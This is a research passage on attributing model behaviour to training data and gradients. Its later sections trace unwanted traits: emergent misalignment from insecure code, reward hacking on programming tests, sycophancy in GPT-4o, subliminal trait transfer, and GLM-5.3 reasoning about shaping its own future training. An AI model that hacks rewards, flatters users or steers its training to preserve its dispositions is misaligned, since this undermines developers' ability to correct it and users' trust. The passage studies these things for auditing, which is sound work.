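Exact attribution over a whole run has to follow each change through every later step, as the formula for D did for a component. Bae and colleagues avoid storing every step with a method called SOURCE. They divide the run into a few segments and treat the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. If a segment has K steps with learning rate η, an example's pull in a direction with curvature σ produces a movement proportional to

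(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

With η = 0.1 and K = 100, this factor is about 1 when σ is 1, as in the influence function. When σ is 0.001, it is about 10, compared with 1,000 in the influence function. The weights would need far more than 100 steps to move that far. Each later segment adds another factor that describes how much of the movement remains.

Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints and compared the predictions with the results of retraining on models of up to 120 million parameters. SOURCE generally outperformed influence functions and TracIn, including on models that had not converged or had trained on two datasets in turn. It takes about as much computation as calculating influence functions at all six checkpoints.

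In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) give each training example's loss a multiplier of 1 and compute the exact derivative of the final output with respect to each multiplier. They start from the finished model and work backwards through training, recovering the state at each step and passing the derivative through that step's update.

In the earlier two-weight example, where the feature is u + v and B copies u into v, the finished feature has a sensitivity of 1 to each weight. When we trace back through B's step, the sensitivity to u rises from 1 to 2, because u affects the feature both directly and through v. A's update therefore scores 2 and B's scores 1, the same as the effects of removing each update.

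To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the data, retrained with the same seed, and calculated the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses. When they removed 1% of the data, the correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. It was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, which they fine-tuned by training small added matrices. The predictions got worse as they removed more data, up to 20%, because a derivative is accurate only for small changes.

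MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each output, and each pass takes three to five times as much compute as training, so auditing many features would take a lot of compute. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the compute by attributing weighted combinations of outputs and using them to estimate the rest. They tested this on an image classifier and a 92-million-parameter language model.

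Another requirement is that the derivative change little when the data changes slightly. Ilyas and Engstrom say that many standard training procedures don't meet this requirement. They found that training for a few hundred steps before the attributed run was enough to meet it, but the method then can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC on language models trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic in *MathaMAGICal*. In an 86-million-parameter model, the derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step as it passed backwards. Over 30,518 steps, growth of 0.4% compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³, which is too large for a standard 32-bit number, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the derivative's size prevented the overflow, but the scores then had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.17 with retraining in two runs. Both figures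 are imprecise because each run had only 12 retrained models. A measured correlation of 0.22 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7.

Short windows worked much better. In a 152-million-parameter model, the median correlation was at least 0.99 in three of four 100-step windows and at least 0.86 in the fourth. In the smaller model, the correlation fell to −0.08 for a 400-step window, though the batch size also differed. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) similarly attributes one type of error in related methods to the learning rate and the length of the run.

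Even accurate scores applied only to the run they were computed for. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimiser, the rankings of individual blocks of text had correlations of only −0.01 to 0.09 with the original ones. Patterns across types of data were more stable. Worked arithmetic examples were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, so their average score was close to zero even though the model needed them. Deleting all of them over eight passes through the data left the model unable to solve any of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after random deletion. Part of this effect may come from format, because the worked examples looked like the test.

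### Two runs that differ in one example

The most direct way to measure one example's effect is to train twice and change only that example. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, did this with 32 GPT-2 models of 124 million parameters, using eight seeds in each of four conditions. In three conditions, they replaced one of the 256 rows in the batch at step 200 of 9,536 with text containing a 194-token passage. One passage was about a person who appeared four times in the training data, one was about an invented person, and one was random characters. The fourth condition kept the original row. Models with the same seed were bit-for-bit identical up to the replacement.

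Fifty steps later, models that had seen the invented person's passage predicted it 0.039 nats per token better than models that had seen the real person's passage. In the reverse comparison, the advantage was 0.044 nats. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect either difference.

The evidence that the models forgot is stronger for the invented person, because the experiment could reliably have detected a final difference of 0.025 nats, which is smaller than the initial difference. For the real person, it could reliably have detected only a difference of at least 0.079 nats, so even the full initial effect might have persisted unnoticed.

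The replaced row still had a lasting effect on the weights. Paired models were 44.1% as far apart as models with different seeds, but the loss barrier between them was only 3.0% as high. A large change in the weights is therefore weak evidence that the model's behaviour changed. The small barrier fits the finding by Kwok and colleagues that training becomes much less sensitive after its earliest steps, since step 200 is about 2% of the way through. Removing a route could still have a large effect, because a route contributes to every batch.

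### Weight directions over time

Lan and colleagues introduced loss change allocation, a method for finding where in the weights learning took place. At each step, it multiplies each weight's gradient by that weight's movement. If the gradient is (−3, 1) and both weights increase by 0.1, the first weight gets −0.3 and the second gets +0.1. The first weight's movement lowers the loss and the second's raises it, for a net fall of about 0.2.

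We could also describe the same step with two diagonal directions, one in which both weights increase equally and one in which they change by equal and opposite amounts. All the movement is along the first diagonal, so it gets the full −0.2 and the second gets zero. This allocation depends on the chosen directions, just as the split by route depends on the chosen activation.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* uses this freedom in a method called POLCA. POLCA takes the directions in which the loss has the highest curvature at successive checkpoints and calculates how movement along each one changed the loss on individual tokens, correcting for curvature. It then groups tokens whose losses changed at similar times along the same direction.

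One test of POLCA used a 9-million-parameter transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. The aim was to find the tokens that required carrying a digit. When tokens were grouped by their ordinary loss curves, carries made up at most 51% of any group. The highest share was 79% with loss change allocation for single weights and 97% with POLCA. Because POLCA groups the tokens separately for each of up to 50 directions, it has more chances to produce one very pure group. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 retained directions had at least one group with a simple grammatical description.

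The grouping leaves out directions along which the average loss rose, and tokens whose own loss rose along a direction. In the addition task, the token filter removed an average of 2,361 of the 5,000 tokens per direction. The remaining contributions therefore don't account for the whole change in loss.

POLCA also doesn't identify what moved the weights, because every route and every example in the batch can push along the same direction. Researchers could test whether movement along a direction causes a skill by blocking that movement during training, as Honarvar did in a small model. They could find what produced the movement by projecting the direct, pre-cached and shared updates onto the direction.

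### Examples, steps and weights together

Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, divide a model's output among all combinations of training example, step and weight. They also cover the internal activations, so the method could apply to a feature. Their formula has the form

final output = initial output − (the sum over examples, steps and weights) − (the contribution of weight decay)

ExPLAIND avoids the error of first-order scores by averaging the output's gradient along the straight line between the weights before and after each step. Like the influence score, it uses Adam's actual scale for all the contributions, and it traces momentum back to the examples that produced it. The researchers approximate this average using 100 points on the line. This reproduced every classification in three small models, while using 10 points reproduced only 75% of the classifications by a transformer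 trained on modular addition.

The sum is exact, but its parts don't measure what would change if part of the training signal were removed. In the two-weight example, ExPLAIND would give 1 to each component and so miss A's effect on B. Eichin and colleagues say they didn't design it to give causal explanations. When they used its scores to predict the effect of removing examples from image classifiers' training data, it did about as well as TracIn, and none of the methods did well. Its scores for weights were more useful, since keeping only the highest-scoring weights preserved an image classifier's outputs better than a standard pruning method did. However, this tests which weights the finished model needs, not why they developed.

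They got more direct evidence from an experiment on the modular-addition transformer, which first memorises its training examples and later learns the general rule. The scores suggested that the middle layers had learned a useful representation before the outer layers adapted to it. The researchers then copied two trained middle layers into an otherwise random network, which learned the rule within 200 steps and skipped the memorisation phase. This result shows that the copied layers are enough to speed up learning, but it doesn't show which training examples or routes produced them.

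Eichin and colleagues applied the method to EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. They had 37 checkpoints but not the original updates, so they took one new training step from each checkpoint on data with a similar composition. The scores reproduced the resulting changes in loss almost exactly. The scores also suggest that learning shifted from MLPs to attention after about 60,000 steps, but they describe the new steps, not the updates that produced the model.

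### Removing a loss term or restricting its updates

A loss often has several terms, for instance L = L₁ + λL₂. Its gradient is G₁ + λG₂, so setting λ to zero removes the second term's contribution. Developers choose these terms, so the effect of a term is easier to act on than the effect of an abstract direction in the weights.

Removing a loss term is different from removing one route that leads to it, because several routes can lead to the same loss term. In the earlier one-weight model with two positions, the full gradient was −10. Removing the loss at position 2 leaves −1, whereas blocking only the path from position 1 to that loss leaves −7.

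Weight decay acts much like an extra loss term. ExPLAIND scores it separately, and in the modular-addition model its relative influence was highest in the final phase of training. That fits the idea that weight decay helps remove memorised solutions. To test whether weight decay is necessary at that stage, researchers would have to resume training from the same checkpoint with and without it. In AdamW, the version of Adam used there, weight decay bypasses the shared scale, so removing it wouldn't immediately change the size of the other updates.

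Gradient routing restricts which weights particular data or loss terms can update. The developer supplies a mask for each kind of example, with a 1 for each weight the example may change and a 0 for the rest, and multiplies the gradient by the mask before the update. For instance, one kind of text could update only a reserved group of neurons. Deleting those neurons after training removes all the weight changes that came directly from that text's gradients.

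Deleting the reserved neurons doesn't necessarily undo the text's total effect, because other data may have trained on activations those neurons helped produce. The two-weight example is a routed run, since A updates only u and B updates only v. Resetting u to zero after training removes only half of A's total effect, because v keeps the value that B copied from u. Routing controls where an update goes, but measuring what that update caused elsewhere requires replaying the training without A. Routing also changes the training run, so it can't show where an ordinary model would have stored the feature.

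### Comparing the methods

Gradient routing changes how a model trains instead of scoring an existing run. The table compares the split by position with the methods that measure or estimate contributions to a run.

| Method | Unit of attribution | Local or whole-run | Checked by retraining? | Cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split by position, with influence scores | Route through one activation | Local scores summed over the run | Only indirectly, through ablations that remove somewhat different gradients | A second run with extra backpropagation | Six-layer Othello transformer |
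| Mechanistic Data Attribution | Training example, for one part of the model | Local scores from a window of training | Yes, up to 160 million parameters | 12 to 384 GPU-hours for scoring | 7 billion parameters, without retraining |
| SOURCE | Training example | Whole run, approximated from checkpoints | Yes | About six influence-function calculations | 120 million parameters |
| MAGIC | Training example | Whole run, for small changes | Yes, but in pretraining it worked only over short windows | Three to five training runs per output | 2 billion parameters, in fine-tuning |
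| Paired pretraining | One row of one batch | Whole run | The method is itself retraining | One extra run per change and seed | 124 million parameters |
| POLCA | Weight direction, for each token | Local scores summed over the run | No | Curvature calculations at many checkpoints | 40 million parameters |
| ExPLAIND | Example, step and weight | Exact sum over the run | Yes, for data removal in small image models, with poor results | About 100 gradient calculations per step | 1.7 billion parameters, with simulated updates |

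MAGIC's calculation could also score routes if we gave a multiplier to each of the direct, pre-cached and shared components, rather than to each example. One backward pass through the run would then show how a small change in each component's strength affects the finished feature, including through its effect on later updates. This follows from the chain rule, but nobody appears to have tried it.

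The stop-gradient must block gradients when the program computes the components, but not when it differentiates through the training steps. If it also blocked them there, the calculation would miss how changes in the chosen activation alter the components. Given the results of Lee and colleagues, a sensible first test would cover about 100 steps while the feature is forming. Researchers could weaken each component by 1%, retrain from the same checkpoint, and compare the change in the feature with the prediction. They could then remove the component completely to see how well the prediction holds for a larger change.

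## Tracing unwanted capabilities and dispositions to their source in training

Researchers study induction heads and Othello squares because they are easy to measure. Developers have a more pressing reason to look for causes when a model flatters its users, deceives them or cheats on tests, because they want to get rid of these behaviors. The strongest evidence about what causes them comes from controlled retraining, in which researchers train models that differ in one respect and compare them. An attribution score is weaker evidence because it only estimates contributions within one training run. A developer's retrospective account is weaker still if the developer reconstructed the cause without retraining a model. The table grades some well-documented cases.

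| Trait | Suspected cause | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers on many subjects | Fine-tuning on insecure code | Controlled retraining |
| Harmful behaviour outside programming | Learning to cheat on programming tests | Controlled retraining |
| A liking for cats | Fine-tuning on another model's lists of numbers | Controlled retraining |
| Following users' wrong hints | Hints that were often right during training | Controlled retraining, with an attribution score |
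| Flattery in GPT-4o | Several changes to training in combination | Retrospective account |
| Frequent mentions of goblins in ChatGPT | A reward for a playful personality | Retrospective account, with a comparison of reward scores |
| Reasoning about future training in GLM-5.3 | Reward-seeking learned earlier | Transcripts only |

These studies vary the data, the prompts or the rewards, and don't split the gradient by route. At best they measure a total effect.

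### Insecure code and broad misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on examples in which an assistant answers coding requests with insecure code and doesn't warn the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The effect is known as emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe the original experiment and its two control datasets:

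| Dataset | User's request | Assistant's code |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure | An ordinary coding task | Insecure |
| Secure | An ordinary coding task | Secure |
| Educational | Insecure code for a stated legitimate purpose | Insecure |

Only the first dataset produced broad misalignment. The comparison with the educational dataset is the more informative one because the assistant's code is the same in both. It suggests that insecure code causes broad misalignment only when the request doesn't explain why the code is insecure.

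The comparison with secure code may not isolate the effect of the answers. Dubiński and colleagues say that the secure and insecure datasets use the same user prompts, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports an overlap of less than 5%. If the overlap is that low, the two groups of models were also trained on mostly different requests, which could explain some of the difference between them. The other twelve datasets in that benchmark's main experiments have controls with closely matched prompts, so they better isolate the effect of the answers.

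The size of the effect depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions they had registered in advance. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 new prompts, training on insecure code raised misalignment in GPT-4o by 13.4 percentage points.

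They also trained 12 open models on both secure and insecure code, with two random seeds each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, two of the largest, became significantly more misaligned with both seeds; three others did with one. The same data can therefore produce the trait in one model and not in another, so something in the model's earlier training, or its size, must also contribute.

Schreiber and Goldstein compared checkpoints from the insecure and secure runs to find the last one at which alignment did not differ significantly. For DeepSeek-V3.1, this was step 8 of 40, by which time the model had learned at least 93% of the insecure coding skill. They conclude that the misalignment comes from continuing to train the model after it has learned its task.

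This is good evidence for stopping early, but it doesn't show that the last 32 steps built the trait. An early update can be essential to a feature that becomes visible only after a later update, as when the feature depends on the product of two weights. A difference can also be real before it is statistically significant. It would help to train one model on insecure code for eight steps and then on secure code, and another in the reverse order.

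None of this identifies which component of the gradient produced a feature. If a feature such as "this assistant means harm" forms at the first token of an answer, the signal for it could be direct, shared, or pre-cached from losses on later lines of code. Schreiber and Goldstein's runs had only 43 steps, so scoring the three components would take far less compute here than in pretraining.

### Traits that depend on the test prompt

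An experiment can also miss a trait by testing for it in the wrong context. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the educational dataset with seven seeds. On the usual questions, the models almost never gave misaligned answers, as in the original study. When the questions were worded to resemble the training requests, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. GPT-4o showed no clear effect, with a rate of 0.3%.

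So for GPT-4.1, stating a legitimate purpose did not stop the insecure code from producing the trait. It mostly changed when the trait appeared.

Diluting the data has a similar result. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and tested GPT-4o with and without a system prompt that asks for answers formatted as a Python string.

| Insecure code in the mix | Misaligned answers, standard test | Misaligned answers, with the coding prompt |
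|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |

With the coding prompt, replacing even four fifths of the insecure code with harmless data made little difference to the trait, although replacing a tenth was enough to make it seem to disappear on the standard test. Further training on harmless conversations was more effective. After 10,000 of them, the rate with the coding prompt was 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without the prompt.

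### Reward hacking and the wording of the training prompt

In reinforcement learning, a model writes outputs, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by making a programming test pass without solving the problem. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to reward hack in the company's training environments also became misaligned in other ways.

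According to Dubiński and colleagues, the Anthropic team substantially reduced this misalignment with inoculation prompting, which adds a statement to the training prompt that makes the behaviour acceptable, such as "reward hacking is allowed on this task". Training still rewards the model for hacking, but hacking no longer goes against its instructions.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) is an independent replication in a simpler, publicly available environment, with four or five training runs per condition. Learning to hack increased misalignment. Inoculation prompting and closing the loopholes in the environment each reduced the increase.

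We can treat this as a mediation problem, with the flawed reward as the cause, hacking as the mediator and misalignment as the outcome. Closing the loopholes prevents hacking, and the resulting fall in misalignment suggests that the flawed reward acts through hacking. Inoculation changes how hacking affects misalignment. It isolates the effect of the added statement only if models hack about equally often with and without it, so studies should report both hacking rates.

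*Shallow Beliefs* also tried to inoculate models in advance by fine-tuning them on synthetic documents designed to implant a belief. Behavioural tests suggested that the models had acquired the belief, but learning to hack still made them misaligned. The content of the prompt during the updates may therefore matter more than what the model learned beforehand.

Inoculation can also tie a trait to the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, with a system prompt that told it to do so. They then asked it unrelated questions under the same prompt. Its answers were misaligned 11.6% of the time when GPT-4.1 itself had written the false answers in the training data, and 21.6% of the time when another model, Qwen3-32B, had written them. Who wrote the training data can therefore matter as well as its content, which is important when a model trains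 on its own outputs.

### Subliminal learning

Developers often filter training data by its content, on the assumption that a reader could recognise what causes a trait. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025, is a counterexample. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune a student model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes comes to prefer cats too, although cats appear nowhere in its fine-tuning data.

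The natural comparison is a student trained on numbers that the same teacher generated without the instruction about cats. The numbers are the only link between teacher and student, so any difference between the two students must come from the numbers.

The trait reportedly passes only between models with related starting weights, and a short calculation suggests why. Let the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small vector d, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights for some input. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd. If the student trains to reduce half the squared difference, one step of gradient descent changes its weights by

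ηJᵀJd

The inner product of this step with d is η‖Jd‖², which is never negative. Imitating the teacher therefore moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them, whatever the input is about. If the two models started from unrelated weights, d isn't small and the approximation fails.

The calculation doesn't guarantee that the trait itself grows at every step, and it doesn't directly apply to a teacher that has the same weights as the student and differs only in its prompt.

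The fine-tuning method may be part of the cause. As its title indicates, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily check whether this explanation applies to those models. If it does, the numbers pass on the trait only when a model is trained on them in a certain way.

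Subliminal learning is hard to audit because removing any one list of numbers would probably change very little, so scores for single examples could all be close to zero. The student may also acquire related traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that traits form clusters, and that students first pick up similar traits together and only later differ more clearly. An auditor who suspects a preference for cats should therefore also test for related preferences, to avoid mistaking a general shift for a specific one.

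### Two accounts from OpenAI

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had looked beneficial individually but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

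The evidence OpenAI gives doesn't establish an interaction, though this sounds like one. The company had no deployment test for sycophancy at the time, so each change could have made the model slightly more sycophantic without anyone noticing, and the effects could have added up without interacting. Training a model with each of the eight combinations of the three changes and testing each model for sycophancy would distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI reported no such experiment.

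The second, more detailed account is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which traces a verbal habit that spread through several generations of models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. The company later found that users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as other users.

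The investigators compared outputs for the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward for the Nerdy personality favoured the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets they examined. During training, the use of these words grew by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it, although the reward applied only to samples with the prompt.

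OpenAI gives two reasons for the spread. The reward may have changed the model's style in general, and some of the rewarded outputs ended up in data for later supervised fine-tuning. GPT-5.5 used the words "goblin" and "gremlin" even more than GPT-5.4, though OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5. The investigators found many instances of both words in its fine-tuning data.

The comparison of scores is good evidence that the reward favoured the habit, but it doesn't show how much of the habit came from the reward's own updates and how much from the reused outputs. We could find out by training one model without the Nerdy reward, but on fine-tuning data written by models trained with it. This is a nested counterfactual, as in the drug and aspirin example. Comparing that model with one trained with neither the reward nor the reused outputs would give the effect of the outputs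 alone.

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. Doing both at once was sensible if the aim was to get rid of goblins, but if they later became less common, we couldn't tell which measure had worked.

### When a model's outputs become its training data

The goblins spread partly because outputs became training data in a later stage. In reinforcement learning, outputs become training data at every step. If an update makes one kind of answer more common, the next batch will tend to contain more of them, and they can be rewarded again. A cause can therefore act by changing which outputs the model samples. A stop-gradient can't block this effect, because no gradient passes through the sampling. Splitting the gradient doesn't capture it either, because the split is computed on a batch that has already been sampled.

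Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the effect with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be the amount of some trait in an output, and ω the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The change in the average trait is then

change in average s = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × (change in s)]

The covariance Cov(ω, s) is positive if the update favours outputs that have the trait. The second term covers cases where the same output gets a different score after the update, which can happen if s measures an internal activation. This term is zero if s depends only on the text.

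In an invented example, half of a model's answers are correct. Flattery appears in 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so it appears in 60% of all answers. An update multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.1 and of each wrong answer by 0.9. Flattery then appears in 0.5 × 0.8 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 62% of answers. The reward did not depend on flattery, but flattery became more common because it appeared more often in correct answers than in wrong ones.

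Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompts included a hint from a user, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The hint's accuracy varied across runs from 10% to 90%. After training, they tested whether changing a wrong hint changed the model's answer.

| Hints that were right in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
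|---|---|
| 10% or 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

This controlled retraining shows that reliable hints can make a model sycophantic even when the reward is for correct answers. At 50%, one run was almost completely sycophantic and the others were not, so the average doesn't describe a typical run.

The sum of the covariances matched the change in sycophancy to within 0.016 on average. This match supports the measurement but doesn't test a causal theory, because the equation is an identity and would hold whatever had caused the probabilities to change. Soubki and colleagues call it an accounting method, not a forecast. The covariance also can't distinguish a trait that only accompanies good answers from one that produces them. In this experiment, following a hint was a way to get the reward when the hint was right, unlike the flattery in the invented example.

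In their second experiment, they tracked 15 sparse-autoencoder features at layer 12 of a 2-billion-parameter model while it trained on school mathematics problems. They updated only the layers above, so the features' strength on any given text couldn't change. But their average strength in the model's own outputs did change, because the model began to write different texts. Features that had accompanied correct answers at the start generally became stronger, and those that had accompanied wrong answers became weaker.

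An influence score would be zero for all 15 features because it measures changes in an activation on a fixed input. To tell whether training changed how the network represents a property or only which text it samples, an auditor can save some outputs from before and after training and run both models on both sets. If a feature differs between the models on the same text, the representation has changed. If it differs only between the sets of text, the change came from sampling.

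We can extend the earlier replay procedure to measure the sampling route. Suppose we want to know how a reward term produced a trait.

1. Train with the term on, and save every output along with its scores.
2. Return to the same starting weights and train with the term off, but on the saved outputs.
3. Train with the term off again, and let the model write its own outputs.

Comparing the first two models gives the term's effect with the outputs held fixed, and comparing the last two gives its effect through sampling. Like the original procedure, this design comes from the definitions, not from a published experiment. Its weak point is the second run, where the model trains on outputs it might never have written. The trivia experiment with GPT-4.1 suggests that this alone can change how much of a trait a model acquires.

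A trait has to occur before training can reinforce it. Behaviours that are common at the start are sampled more often, so they have more chances to be rewarded. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates this pattern under the name "rich-get-richer" dynamics. When a trait grows during reinforcement learning, part of the cause may therefore lie in pretraining. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

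Sampling also lets a model's own reasoning affect its training. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, October 2026) describes transcripts from routine tests in which the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally wrote, unprompted, that its outputs might be used for training and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. It sometimes took this into account when deciding what to do, even in settings that didn't mention training.

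If a model reasons like this during actual training, a disposition can influence which outputs get reinforced and so help preserve itself. In the examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals its developers would approve of, but the same reasoning could protect bad ones. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning grew out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. They had transcripts but no comparison runs, so it is still unclear where the reasoning came from and how it affected the final weights.

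### An audit in six steps

A developer with full records could investigate an unwanted trait as follows.

1. Define the trait and how to measure it before looking for causes. The test should include prompts that resemble the suspected training data as well as neutral ones, since some traits appear only in context. For an internal feature, the definition should say whether it means a fixed direction or any direction that encodes the property.
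2. Log what a replay needs. For reinforcement learning, this includes every sampled output, its probability at the time and its score from each reward term. The hint experiment produced 12,800 outputs per run, which is a trivial amount of text.
3. Score the candidates. Influence scores, data attribution and covariances with reward can reduce a long list of possible causes to a few. They should decide only what to test next.
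4. Ablate the leading candidates by retraining. Replace suspect data with harmless data for the same prompts instead of deleting it, and add a control run that replaces random data of the same size. Adding the suspect data to a clean run tests whether it is enough to produce the trait.
5. Test the candidates in combination, which takes eight runs for three candidates.
6. Repeat everything with new seeds, and report each run as well as the average.

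Selvendran (2026), in *CO-GRAFT*, gives an example of the fifth step, though for improvements rather than unwanted traits. He divided a search agent's work into four roles, such as writing queries and extracting the final answer, and let either the trained model or its predecessor fill each one. He tested all 16 combinations and found that better queries accounted for at most 15% of the gain from reinforcement learning, and that in some smaller models the gain depended on two roles improving together. Because he swapped finished models without retraining them, the experiment shows where the agent improved but not which part of the training signal caused the improvement.

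The compute required depends almost entirely on the length of the run. Eight combinations with five seeds each make 40 runs. For fine-tuning runs of 43 steps, like Schreiber and Goldstein's, that is 1,720 steps in total, which a university group could manage with a model of moderate size. Pretraining a large model 40 times is not feasible. If the developer can narrow the trait's emergence down to 1% of the run and restart from a checkpoint, the 40 branches together use about 40% of the compute of the original training. That may still be too much, but testing a single candidate with three seeds would take six branches, or 6%.

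An experiment with few seeds can miss a real cause. If a cause produces a trait in one run out of three, as the hints that were right half the time did, there is a 30% chance that none of three seeds will show the trait. The chance falls to 13% with five seeds and under 2% with ten.

Measuring rare behaviour also takes many test answers. The usual test for emergent misalignment has eight questions with 100 answers each. At a rate of 0.41%, we would expect only about three misaligned answers out of 800. Testing 40 models with two kinds of prompt would take 64,000 answers, and measuring a rare trait would take several times that.

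### Whether narrow test models mislead

Most of the controlled evidence comes from models that researchers fine-tuned on one narrow dataset to produce a trait. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that such models can be poor proxies for models with ordinary, broad training. They studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, including some with emergent misalignment and one that had acquired a preference for cats from training on numbers.

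For each fine-tuned model, researchers computed the average difference in activations before and after fine-tuning on the first five tokens of unrelated web texts. They gave the results to an AI agent and asked it to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. The agent identified the general purpose in 91% of cases after asking the models five questions. Without the activation differences, it succeeded in only 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. Broad fine-tuning for chat left few or no such traces.

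Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. All the examples in a narrow dataset share a theme, so a model can reduce its loss by representing that theme all the time. When the researchers replaced the activations along the direction of the trace with those of the original model, all three models tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of them got better at predicting ordinary web text.

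In a narrow training run, nearly every example pushes the weights the same way, so an attribution method can succeed by finding what all the examples have in common. In ordinary training, the cause may be a small part of a varied dataset, and other data may strengthen or counteract it. Success on narrowly trained models could therefore be weak evidence that a method will work on ordinary ones.

One response is to make the test models less narrow by mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data, as Minder and colleagues did. Adding one unrelated example for every ten narrow ones already weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above 2 on a five-point scale. The models also learned the intended false facts less well, especially the smallest Llama model, so researchers have to check that the model still has the trait they want to explain.

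The traits also seem to arise in broader training. In the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment appeared in mixtures with as little as 5% insecure code, though only when prompts resembled the code. The goblins arose in commercial training, from a reward for one personality among many. But these cases suggest that a trait may take a different form in broad training, so a cause found in a narrow model is better treated as a hypothesis about the broad one.

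Researchers could test auditing methods the same way as the agent. One team would plant a known cause in a varied training run, and a second team would try to identify it without being told what it was. The agent had only the models before and after fine-tuning, and it failed once half the data was unrelated. A team with the training logs could also retrain the model without each suspected cause, and researchers could check the results against the planted cause to measure how often this method gives the right answer.
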